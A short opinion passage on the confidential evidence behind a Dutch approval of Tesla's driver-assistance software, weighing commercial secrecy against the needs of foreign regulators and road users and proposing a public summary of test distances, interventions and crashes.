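The evidence behind the approval is secret, which has led to a dispute. A maker has a fair reason to withhold some of it, since detailed test results could help competitors copy its software or show people how to defeat the driver monitoring. But officials in other countries have to decide whether to accept the Dutch judgement, and cyclists and pedestrians bear part of the risk without being able to check it. The quality of the evidence matters more because American figures for Tesla come from different roads, signs and traffic rules.

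Officials in the other countries should be able to read the whole file in confidence. The public needs only a summary, which could give the distance tested on each type of road, how often the supervising drivers intervened and why, the crashes, and the conditions in which the system performed worst. None of that would reveal how the software works.
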